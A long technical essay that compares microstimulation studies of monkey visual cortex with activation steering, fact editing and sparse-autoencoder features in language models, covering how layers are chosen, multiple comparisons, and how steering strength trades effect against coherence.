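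Chen and colleagues chose steering layers for traits such as sycophancy by experiment. Heyman and Vandeputte later found that, in 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the chosen layer was the last one with a high local contribution or the one right after it. The accumulated change also began to level off near that layer. This makes sense if a steering vector stands in for an instruction, because by that depth the model has taken in most of the instruction and still has many layers left to act on it.

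The 8 out of 9 matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues never tested one of the three models, so Heyman and Vandeputte set its layer themselves. Only the other six combinations compare the profile with an independent search. The layers also hardly varied, with seven combinations using layer 16 and the other two using layer 20. Within each model, the profiles for the three traits were nearly the same, so the nine combinations are closer to three independent tests. A stronger test would be to predict the layer from the profile in a new model before running the sweep.

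### When the best layer depends on the prompt

All these methods look for one layer per behavior. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that a behavior may have no single best layer, and they prove by example that the best layer can depend on the input. In their toy model, which has a vocabulary of four tokens, the best place to add a difference-of-means vector is the first layer for two of the tokens and the second layer for the other two.

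Suppose, for instance, that layer 1 holds a single number a, that layer 2 turns it into b = max(0, a), and that a larger b makes the behavior more likely. Examples that show the behavior have a = 2, and the others have a = −2. The steering vector is then 2 − (−2) = 4 at layer 1 and 2 − 0 = 2 at layer 2.

| Input | b without steering | b after adding 4 at layer 1 | b after adding 2 at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
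| a = 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| a = −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Layer 1 is the better site for the first input. Layer 2 is better for the second, because most of the push at layer 1 goes into raising a negative value to zero, which has no effect on b.

Gadgil and colleagues tried steering at every layer for each prompt in 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured steerability, the slope of the model's preference against the steering coefficient. Using each prompt's own best layer instead of the best single layer for the behavior raised average steerability by 55 percent in a Llama 2 model and by 86 percent in a Qwen model. On average, a prompt's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the best single layer in the Llama model and 6.5 layers away in the Qwen model.

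These gains are an upper limit. They come from steering each prompt at every layer and keeping the best result, which can't be worse than the fixed layer's because the fixed layer is one of the candidates. A practical method has to predict the best layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning, and tested the network on prompts not used in training. Average steerability rose 19 percent in the Llama model, from 1.259 to 1.502, and 12 percent in the Qwen model, from 1.493 to 1.675. These increases are roughly a third of the upper limit in one model and a seventh in the other.

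Part of the variation between prompts is therefore predictable, but most of it is not yet. Predicting the layer helps more where steering at a fixed layer fails outright. When the Llama model's task was to give safer free-text answers, steering at the fixed layer had a slightly negative average effect (−0.045), while steering at the predicted layers had a positive one (0.857).

An experimenter cannot find the best electrode for each trial in this way, because no two trials find a brain in the same state.

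### Which activations should the vector come from?

In a steering experiment, researchers also search for the activations from which to build the vector. An MT experimenter has no such choice, because the neurons at the electrode's tip determine what signal the current produces. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention method the same and varied only the activations they used to build the vector. Their 20 target behaviors included mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers.

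The researchers varied whether the model read an instruction and a question, both of these plus an answer that followed the instruction, or the answer alone. They also tried both the last token's activation and the average over all tokens. They counted a steered response as a success only if it showed the target behavior and remained readable.

Hundia and colleagues compared three similar options for free-text responses, scoring each from 0 to 1 by how strongly the behavior appeared. The last column of the table shows their scores at the best layer, averaged over five behaviors and three models. The two columns use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared.

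| What the model read | Activation | Success rate, Ye and colleagues | Best-layer score, Hundia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.476 | 0.95 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.333 | not tested |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.426 | 0.89 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.248 | 0.71 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.216 | not tested |
| Answer only | Average | 0.198 | not tested |

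The three options common to both studies rank in the same order in each, even though Hundia and colleagues averaged over only the answer's tokens and left out the instruction when the model read an answer. The best source is the activations just before the model starts to respond. Text that already shows the behavior is a surprisingly poor source. For example, averaging over emoji-filled answers gives a weaker emoji vector than using the activations right after the request for emojis.

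Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the activation at the end of the prompt has to prepare the coming response, while the activation after the answer may only record that emojis have appeared. To test this, they wrote prompts that stop mid-answer, just before the target word, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" for the target "dog". Prompts with an instruction, three worked examples and then such an unfinished sentence gave the strongest vectors in all three models.

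The source of the vectors also affects how easy it is to find a good layer. Hundia and colleagues found that the layer with the highest d′ gave 89 percent of the best layer's improvement when the vectors came from averaged answers, 80 percent when they came from the end of the prompt, and 33 percent when they came from the last token of the answer. The source that steers best is not the one for which choosing a layer by d′ works best, so an experimenter who uses that source should try several layers.

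### The price of a search, and of searching too much

Testing a site takes far more work in a brain than in a model. DeAngelis and Newsome tested 102 sites in three monkeys, a large number for this kind of work, and each site needed its own recordings and many trials. An implanted array offers more positions at once, but they are fixed, and the signal in one of Mehrer and colleagues' two animals faded before they could finish. Hundia and colleagues, by contrast, tested 110 combinations of layer and coefficient for each behavior in each model.

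A search of a model is exhaustive only within the limits the experimenter sets. Ye and colleagues varied the layer they took the vector from, the layer they added it to, and its coefficient. With 32 layers and five coefficients, there are 32 × 32 × 5 = 5,120 combinations. Varying the token position or choosing several layers at a time would multiply that number further.

A large search also makes it easy to pick a setting that did well only by chance. Suppose an experimenter tests 110 settings on 50 questions each, and none has any effect, so that each gives the desired answer half the time in the long run. The scores will scatter around 25, and if the settings vary independently, the best is more likely than not to reach 34, which looks like an increase from 50 to 68 percent. In a real sweep, all settings face the same questions and neighboring layers behave alike, which reduces this effect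 but does not eliminate it.

Neuroscientists know the problem from a famous demonstration in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. The analysis tested thousands of points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that research on the inner workings of AI models produces similar artifacts. It argues that correcting for multiple comparisons will not be enough, because the field's statistical problems are more fundamental.

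Small samples make choosing the best setting even less reliable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search that scored each combination of two layers and five coefficients on five questions, then refined the best coefficient in steps of 0.1. If a trait's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 across questions, an average over five questions has a standard error of about 9 points. Such a search can find a setting that works, but it can hardly distinguish a coefficient of 2.1 from one of 2.2.

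The remedy is to measure the chosen site on data that was not used to choose it. Hundia and colleagues selected the site on validation questions and reported results on test questions, although with 50 of each, a single reported rate can still be off by 10 points or more. Ye and colleagues instead reported the best score on their grid, which makes every success rate in the table somewhat too high. The comparison between sources is still valid as long as the grid was equally large for each.

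Choosing a site from indirect evidence gives similar protection. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chose layer 40 based on the probe's accuracy, so its result of 86 percent is not the best of many attempts at steering. The MT experimenters likewise chose each site by its tuning before they stimulated it. An experimenter who instead stimulates many sites and keeps the most effective one needs a fresh set of trials at that site before reporting the size of the effect.

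## Does a site that represents something also drive behavior?

Choosing a site by its tuning, or by the accuracy of a probe, assumes that later stages use the information an experimenter can decode from the site's activity. The early MT experiments gave some reason to doubt this, because the current had no significant effect at about half of the direction-tuned sites that Newsome and colleagues stimulated. Some of the effects may have been too small to detect, but DeAngelis and Newsome suspected that the effective and ineffective sites differed in a property that nobody had measured.

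### Direction columns with little effect on direction judgments

The property was tuning for binocular disparity, the cue to depth. All 102 sites that they stimulated, in three monkeys, were strongly tuned for direction, and disparity tuning played no part in choosing them. At each site they then measured how much the neurons' firing depended on disparity, using the index

DTI = (Rmax − Rmin)/(Rmax − S)

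where Rmax is the response to the best disparity, Rmin the response to the worst, and S the firing rate with no stimulus. If neurons fire 75 times per second with no stimulus, 375 times at the best disparity and 225 times at the worst, the index is 150/300 = 0.5. An index near 0 means that disparity hardly matters, and an index near 1 means that the neurons barely respond at the worst disparity.

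The monkeys judged only the direction of the dots, so disparity was irrelevant to the task. DeAngelis and Newsome still showed the dots at close to the disparity that each site's neurons responded to best, so that the stimulus always drove them well. At a site with an index of 0.37, the current had the same effect as an extra 38.7 percent of correlated dots. At a site in the same monkey with an index of 0.87, it had no significant effect. For each animal, the table gives the correlation between the index and the size of the shift. It also gives the animal's threshold, which is the strength of motion it needed to judge direction reliably without current.

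| Monkey | Sites | Correlation of disparity tuning with shift | Threshold (correlated dots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5% |
| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −0.025 | 16.1% |

In monkeys S and T, the current almost always shifted choices at sites with an index below 0.5, but shifted them much less often at sites above 0.5. Disparity tuning accounted for 48 percent of the variation in the shifts in monkey S and 27 percent in monkey T. In monkey R it accounted for none, and current at strongly disparity-tuned sites often changed the animal's choices.

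### Why would a monkey ignore good information?

DeAngelis and Newsome found no sign that disparity-tuned sites carry poorer information about direction, which would have been the simplest explanation. In 571 other recordings from MT, disparity tuning was unrelated to the strength (r = 0.09) or breadth (r = 0.07) of direction tuning. At the stimulated sites, neurons with strong disparity tuning responded just as vigorously as the others, and preferred directions varied no more in the surrounding 400 micrometers. The comparison of tuning strength is indirect because there was no time to measure full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites.

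Current applied at disparity-tuned sites could influence behavior in a task where their depth signal mattered, which suggests that the tissue there does not itself make the current ineffective. Monkey T later learned to judge whether dots were nearer or farther than the point it was looking at. In that task the relation reversed. Across 32 sites, stronger disparity tuning went with larger shifts in depth judgments (r = 0.45).

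DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule out that disparity-tuned columns send their output only to circuits that judge depth, though monkey R would then need to be wired differently from the other two. They prefer to explain the results by the strategy each animal learned in training. The dots appeared at many disparities, and columns without disparity tuning respond well to all of them, so an animal can rely on the same columns throughout. An animal that also uses the disparity-tuned columns has more information available, but it must draw on different columns as the disparity changes. Monkey R had the lowest threshold, as expected if it used both kinds of column. This supports the explanation only weakly, because it compares one animal with two.

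The readout could also change at a single site. At one site with an index of 0.55, the current had the same effect as adding 17 percent correlated dots when the dots were at the preferred disparity. The effect disappeared when the experimenters moved the dots to a nonpreferred disparity, and returned at 17 percent when they moved them back. Across the 65 sites where they could make this comparison, the current's effect tended to depend more on the dots' disparity where disparity tuning was stronger, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.37). This may be partly because they had chosen the sites for uniform direction tuning, so disparity preferences could vary close to the electrode.

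When the task does require both properties, sites that combine them can drive choices. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* (V5 is another name for MT), monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating, which depends on whether the dots moving one way are in front of or behind the others. Stimulation biased these judgments, but the strength of disparity tuning predicted the size of the effect in only one of two monkeys (r = 0.45 and 0.07). At face-selective sites in IT, stronger tuning did go with a larger effect.

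### Two depth tasks at the same sites

In the experiments on direction, the ineffective neurons had a second preference that made them awkward to use. *Linking neural representation to function in stereoscopic depth perception* (Uka and DeAngelis, 2006) reports a case in which the sites were the same and only the monkey's task differed.

Both of their tasks tested depth judgments. In the coarse task, a surface of dots lay clearly nearer or farther than the point the monkey was looking at, but a cloud of noise dots partly hid it. In the fine task, which had no noise, the monkey judged whether a disc of dots or the ring of dots around it was nearer, and the difference could be very small. Stimulating MT biased the coarse judgments but had no effect on the fine ones at the same sites, although many individual MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine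 task.

Further recordings suggested why. MT neurons signal absolute disparity, or depth measured from the point of gaze, but comparing the disc with the ring requires relative disparity, the difference between them. If the disc is at 0.30 degrees and the ring at 0.25, the relative disparity is 0.05. Moving both 0.1 degrees farther away leaves it at 0.05 but changes an MT neuron's response. As long as the ring stays where it is, absolute and relative disparity rise and fall together, so an experimenter can still tell from the neuron's firing whether the disc is in front. The monkey's decision, however, apparently doesn't depend on absolute disparity. Cicmil and Krug report that stimulation in V4, another visual area, did bias fine depth judgments.

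They also describe a mismatch, without stimulation, between what neurons encode and what people perceive. Neurons in the visual cortex have consistent tuning for the disparity of "anti-correlated" images, in which each bright dot in one eye's image matches a dark dot in the other's. The disparity can be decoded from the neurons' firing, but people who look at such images see no coherent depth.

### Training can change the readout and leave the tuning alone

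If a site's influence depends on a learned strategy, new training should be able to remove that influence. Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008), in *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT*, used a drug to temporarily silence MT in monkeys trained on the coarse depth task, which severely impaired their performance. After the monkeys learned the fine task, silencing MT no longer impaired even their coarse judgments, although the disparity tuning of MT neurons had not changed.

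Recordings at these sites would have looked the same before and after, so measuring tuning could not have revealed that the monkeys had stopped depending on them. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008), a commentary on the experiment, describes what likely happened. MT's signals were unreliable for the fine task, so the decision circuits came to rely on other areas, perhaps V4 or IT, which contain neurons that signal relative disparity. Those areas could also handle the coarse task, and the monkeys kept using them for it.

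The same is true of motion, the property MT is best known for. Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found that silencing MT impaired monkeys' motion judgments after training on moving dots but had little effect after training on moving stripes. Depending on their training, microstimulation also biased the animals' perception of motion or only added noise. Liu and Pack conclude that training shifts the readout of motion between MT and areas earlier in the visual pathway. The 1990s experiments that made MT the standard example of a site that drives a decision all used monkeys with long practice on moving dots.

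### A signal that the electrode could not isolate

Behavior may still depend on the information a site represents when current applied there doesn't change it. Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012), in *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading*, studied MSTd, an area next to MT. Neurons there are tuned for heading, the animal's own direction of movement. They respond both to the pattern of motion that fills the visual field as the animal moves and to signals from the vestibular system, the inner-ear organs that sense acceleration.

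A monkey sat on a motorized platform with a screen attached and judged whether it was heading slightly left or right of straight ahead. On some trials the platform moved and the screen showed only a fixation point. On others the platform stayed still while simulated stars streamed past on the screen. Gu and colleagues weakened the visual signal until each monkey did about equally well on both kinds of trial, and stimulated 150 sites in two monkeys.

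With visual motion, the current shifted judgments toward the site's preferred heading by an average of 0.89 degrees in one monkey and 1.52 degrees in the other. With platform motion, the average shifts were 0.08 and 0.06 degrees, neither distinguishable from zero. Only 16 of the 150 sites showed significant shifts, and 7 of those were in the direction the tuning predicted, about as many as expected by chance.

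However, vestibular tuning was weaker than visual tuning at the sites. In recordings of the combined activity near the electrode's tip, 145 sites were significantly tuned for visual heading and 59 for vestibular heading. Neighboring neurons also had less similar tuning for vestibular heading. Tuning curves recorded 100 micrometers apart had a median correlation of 0.82 for visual motion and 0.29 for platform motion. A current that excites a mixture of neurons preferring left and right adds little net evidence for either direction, even if the monkey relies on all of them. Gu and colleagues had given priority to sites with vestibular tuning, which should have made an effect easier to find, but they still called the vestibular result inconclusive.

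They then silenced MSTd with a drug, a method that works even if neurons with similar preferences are not clustered together. After two injections in each hemisphere, the smallest heading that the monkeys could judge reliably grew about threefold for visual motion and by 11 to 19 percent for platform motion. Saltwater injections caused no such increase. MSTd therefore does contribute modestly to vestibular judgments.

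In a simulation of 1,000 neurons tuned to both visual and vestibular motion, removing neurons worsened both kinds of judgment by the same proportion, whereas the effects in the monkeys were unequal. Gu and colleagues reproduced the monkeys' pattern by adding a second population with stronger vestibular tuning and leaving it intact. This suggests that the monkeys also used other areas to judge heading from vestibular signals.

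*A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* treats the causal role of the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) in judging heading as unresolved, because one study supported it and a later one challenged it. One might expect VIP to be the best candidate for such a role, since the 2026 review *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* describes it as a place where strong visual and vestibular signals converge in balance.

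### Where a model holds a fact and where an edit can change it

Researchers who edit facts in language models made a similar inference about location. Causal tracing, which obscures the subject of a sentence and then restores activations, appeared to show where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues used its average results to choose which layers to edit. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP so that the model completes a prompt with a false answer, such as the wrong city for the Space Needle.

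In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer they calculated two fractions:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised)/(p_original − p_noised)

rewrite score = (q_after − q_before)/(1 − q_before)

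p is the probability of the true answer and q is the probability of the false one. Suppose the true answer has probability 0.923 on the normal prompt and 0.001 on the noised prompt. If restoring the activations around a layer raises it to 0.5, the tracing effect there is 0.54. If an edit at that layer raises the probability of the false answer from 0.01 to 0.97, the rewrite score is 0.97. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer would also be the easiest to rewrite there.

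The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent, and both together 94.8 percent. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and a related method normally edit, but edits to those layers still worked.

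ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain at most layers. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relation between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success and models, so a ceiling in one score is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

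Tracing and editing answer different questions, but this accounts for only part of the gap between tracing results and editing success. Tracing tests which activations are enough to bring back the true answer when the prompt is damaged. Editing tests which weights can be changed to produce a false answer to an intact prompt. Hase and colleagues designed editing tasks closer to tracing. In the closest, which they call Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the true answer to a prompt whose subject is obscured by noise. Tracing effects were related to success on this task but explained only a small part of it, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

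All layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit can succeed somewhere other than where tracing finds a fact. An edited MLP can add a strong signal for the false answer whether or not that layer normally supplies the true one, as long as later layers respond to the signal. A successful intervention therefore shows that a site *can* drive the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses that site to produce it. Hase and colleagues make a related point about earlier studies that edited a suggested location and treated the change in behavior as confirmation. Such a test doesn't show that the edit would have failed elsewhere.

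### Features that detect and features that produce

More recently, researchers have asked this question about individual directions at a layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and usually name each one after the text that activates it most. If a feature is active on mentions of apples, it seems reasonable to expect that increasing it will make the model write about apples.

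Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate a feature's response to the input from its effect on the output. For each feature, they first apply the logit lens to its direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favors. They then calculate two scores:

- The input score comes from texts on which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of the most activating tokens that are among the 20.
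- The output score comes from an intervention. They greatly increase the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much this raises the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

A feature at layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to forms of the word "primary", which gave it an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its 20 tokens included several forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

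Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features at every layer of two Gemma models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. Representing something and driving behavior are more separate here than in MT, where the same neurons respond to motion and, at many sites, drive judgments of it. A researcher who selects features by what activates them will often choose features that steer poorly.

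To test the output score, they steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 tokens appeared in the text the model wrote. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among features with output scores of at least 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features brought no improvement. Selecting by output score also helped within the later layers alone, so depth doesn't fully explain the result.

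This test favors the output score, since both measures depend on the same 20 tokens. The score is in effect a short steering trial that predicts the outcome of a longer one. A fairer comparison comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Selecting features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the larger model's benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly the gain over the results that AxBench originally reported for SAEs (0.191 and 0.140). Compared with their own unselected features, the gain was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Instructing the model in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

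The middle layers had low scores of both kinds, yet steering for broad traits such as sycophancy often works best there. The output score measures an immediate rise in the probability of particular tokens, so it can miss a feature that changes how the model responds without favoring any one token. A low output score therefore rules out only that immediate effect, and a researcher interested in a trait would need to test the trait itself.

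*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines another common method, which ranks features by how well their activation correlates with the model's behavior and keeps the top few. Across several steering methods and tasks, this ranking did not find the best set. This may be partly because an SAE often splits one concept among several features, so the top-ranked ones carry only some of it. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behavior tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, so a measure of what the activations represent was of some use in finding effective features beyond those ranked highest.

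### When decodable information is also used

Wallisch and Movshon suggest that the success with motion in MT misled neuroscientists about how often a neuron's tuning reveals its function. Strong motion signals occur only in MT and a few closely related areas, so a monkey judging motion has few other sources. Neurons tuned for most other visual properties, including depth, are spread across much of the visual cortex. It is safest to infer that information decoded from a site is used in a task when few other sites carry it, when it has the form the task requires, and when the subject learned the task under conditions that made that site worth using.

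Whatever one layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore succeed by reading something that layer 8 wrote and layer 12 has already used. This means probe accuracy can stay high across many layers while the effect of steering changes greatly, as it did in Billa's small Gemma model. A probe also has the same weakness as the experimenter's decoder in the fine depth task. If two quantities are correlated in the examples, the probe's accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses.

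In the training experiments, practice rerouted the monkeys' computation. If fine-tuning can do the same to a model's, a site chosen before fine-tuning might no longer affect the output, even if a probe there is still accurate. A researcher would then have to repeat the intervention after fine-tuning, not just the probe.

DeAngelis and Newsome's design would work well in a model. They held the relevant tuning constant, let an irrelevant property vary, and measured the effect at every site in units of equivalent evidence. For the restaurant reviews, an experimenter could collect several directions that separate favorable from unfavorable reviews equally well but differ in how much they respond to the review's language. Steering with each direction on English and French prompts would show whether the model relies mainly on the language-neutral ones, as monkeys S and T relied on columns without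 disparity tuning. It would also show whether a direction that responds mostly to French reviews changes the answer only when the prompt is in French.

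## How strong can an intervention be before it stops being specific?

Even at a site whose signal the monkey uses, a current's effect depends on its strength. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993), in *Microstimulation in Visual Area MT*, repeated the random-dot experiment with different currents and pulse frequencies. When they raised the current from 10 to 80 microamperes, the bias toward the site's preferred direction shrank or disappeared in most experiments, and the monkeys often judged the dots less accurately. When they kept the current at 10 microamperes and raised the frequency to 500 pulses per second, the bias remained specific to the preferred direction.

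A strong current can therefore lower both the bias c and the sensitivity b in the logistic formula. If both fall by half, the equivalent evidence c/b stays the same, so an experimenter who varies strength needs to report b and c separately at each level.

### More current or more pulses

The usual explanation is that a larger current activates more neurons, while a higher frequency makes the same neurons fire more often. A common rule of thumb is that the radius of direct activation grows with the square root of the current. If 10 microamperes activates neurons within 85 micrometers, 80 microamperes activates neurons within about 240 micrometers (85 × √8), a volume about 23 times as large. Newsome and colleagues found opposite preferred directions at two sites 250 micrometers apart, so 80 microamperes can activate columns whose effects on the choice cancel out. The rule covers only direct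 activation, and axons can carry the effect farther.

However, the two increases in strength were not equal. With pulses of the same length, 80 microamperes at 200 pulses per second delivers eight times as much charge as the standard setting, while 10 microamperes at 500 pulses per second delivers two and a half times as much. Part of the difference in results could therefore come from the second increase being smaller. An equal comparison would compare 25 microamperes at 200 pulses per second with 10 microamperes at 500.

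Katnani and Gandhi (2012), in *The relative impact of microstimulation parameters on movement generation*, compared the effects of current and frequency in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where a current triggers a rapid eye movement. At 30 sites in two monkeys, they tested 25 to 49 combinations of the two, using 10 to 70 microamperes and 100 to 700 pulses per second. Frequency had the stronger influence on the movements, which changed more gradually with current. Yet combinations with the same total charge, such as 10 microamperes at 200 pulses per second and 20 at 100, had similar effects. These two findings can't both hold exactly, because if only total charge mattered, doubling the current would do as much as doubling the frequency.

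The near-equivalence may not hold in MT. Neighboring places in the superior colliculus produce similar eye movements, so the extra neurons activated by a larger current mostly add to the same movement. In MT, the extra neurons may favor the opposite direction. How much specificity a larger current loses probably depends on how quickly the neurons' preferences change with distance. Later experimenters have still used weak currents for perceptual tasks. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex*, for example, describes currents of 20 or 40 microamperes at 200 pulses per second.

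### How a large addition crowds out the original content

Steering becomes less specific as the coefficient α grows, even though a larger α lengthens the added vector without changing its direction. One reason is that a transformer rescales a copy of the residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP step. The step therefore responds to the vector's direction and not its length, so a larger added vector leaves the original content with a smaller share of the step's input.

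Suppose h has length 100 and v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. The steered vector, h + αv, has length √(100² + α²). Rescaling it to length 1 leaves a component of 100/√(100² + α²) along the original h and a component of α/√(100² + α²) along the steering vector v.

| α | Share of original content | Share of steering vector | Angle between h and h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |
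| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 72° |

The shares are lengths along two perpendicular directions, so their squares add up to 1. At α = 10, the intervention barely reduces the original content's share. Raising α from 100 to 300 increases the steering vector's share by only a third but cuts the original's by more than half. Real models also multiply each entry by a learned weight after rescaling, which the example leaves out.

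A given coefficient also has less effect on longer activations, and *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer. With α = 100, an activation of length 100 turns by 45 degrees, but one of length 300 turns by only 18.

Normalization can weaken the steering vector too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for a Qwen model that solves mathematics problems and found that they worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighboring layers. Adding the vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25, instead of just before it, largely restored performance.

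Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a model steered strongly enough at every token position gives the same prediction for every prompt. Each later layer normalizes its input, so the update it adds stays bounded however large α becomes. The added vector αv therefore eventually outweighs everything else, and the scores for the next token depend on v alone.

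### From a shift in probability to a collapse

Long before that limit, a growing coefficient can reduce the variety of the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and steering changes every token's score in proportion to α. If p(z) is the probability of token z without steering, its steered probability is

p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same product over all tokens)

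where M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts that show the concept minus its average in contexts that don't. Take three tokens and a vector for joy, with M = 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 26% | 57% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% |

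The share of joy words rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, as the monkey's choices do when the motion gets stronger. But "happy" gains probability only up to a point, then loses it to the word with the highest M. A researcher who counted only joy words would think steering kept improving up to α = 6, where the model can write little except "ecstatic".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models and found the same rise and fall for most of the tokens they tracked. The proportion of responses that showed a concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. When it didn't, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token, and the text broke down.

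They also measured cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to α², so doubling the coefficient quadruples the damage. The intended shift starts out roughly proportional to α, so weak steering has the most effect per unit of damage. The proof of the α² relationship assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, so any change to its predictions makes them worse. The measurements matter more, and in all the models they showed cross-entropy rising in a U shape around zero, then leveling off at large coefficients.

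The usable range of steering strengths can be narrow. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a Qwen model with three billion parameters to acknowledge what a user had shared without offering feedback. The steering coefficient was a multiple of the average activation length at the layer. Suitable replies rose from 65 percent without steering to 82 percent at a coefficient of 0.5 and 98 percent at 1.0, but the text became incoherent at 1.5. If the steering vector was roughly orthogonal to the activations, the original activation was about 71 percent as long as the steered one at 1.0 and 55 percent as long at 1.5.

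A score for the target behavior alone cannot reveal such a breakdown. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to make a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model give harmful answers by steering its first 16 layers. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, and only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. The number of coherent answers fell to 63 at strength 3 and to four at strength 5. A low rate of misalignment therefore reflects harmless answers at strength 1 and incoherent text at strength 5.

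Automatic measures of quality can also fail. Researchers often use perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strong steering made some models repeat a word, as in "contentment contentment", which gave them low perplexity. Other models produced incoherent text or switched to another language, and their perplexity rose into the thousands. A check for high perplexity would therefore miss the repetition.

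### Sweeping strength and depth together

The shape of the curve also depends on the layer at which the experimenter measures the effect. In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) steered the 12-layer GPT-2 Small toward reassuring replies. They varied the coefficient α in small steps and used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model preferred a reassuring answer to an unhelpful one at each later layer. When they added the steering vector at layer 0, the preference rose steeply with α at layer 1 but only slightly by layer 11. When they added it at layer 3, the preference at layer 6 rose with α, while a random vector and an orthogonal one had almost no effect.

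Ismail and colleagues call the coefficient α at which the more likely answer changes a tipping point, and in one case it lay near α = 0. But the answer can change without a threshold. If the log-odds of the reassuring answer are a + cα, the answer changes at α = −a/c, so a change near α = 0 may mean only that the unsteered model was almost equally likely to give either answer. To show a real threshold, an experimenter would have to find a change in the slope of the log-odds against α.

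### How readers perceive stronger steering

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had people judge both the intended effect of steering and the damage to the text. They steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, by adding a vector at every layer. Each of 190 participants read the texts for one of 19 prompts, in random order, and rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for comprehensibility. The table gives the average rating of the intended emotion.

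| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

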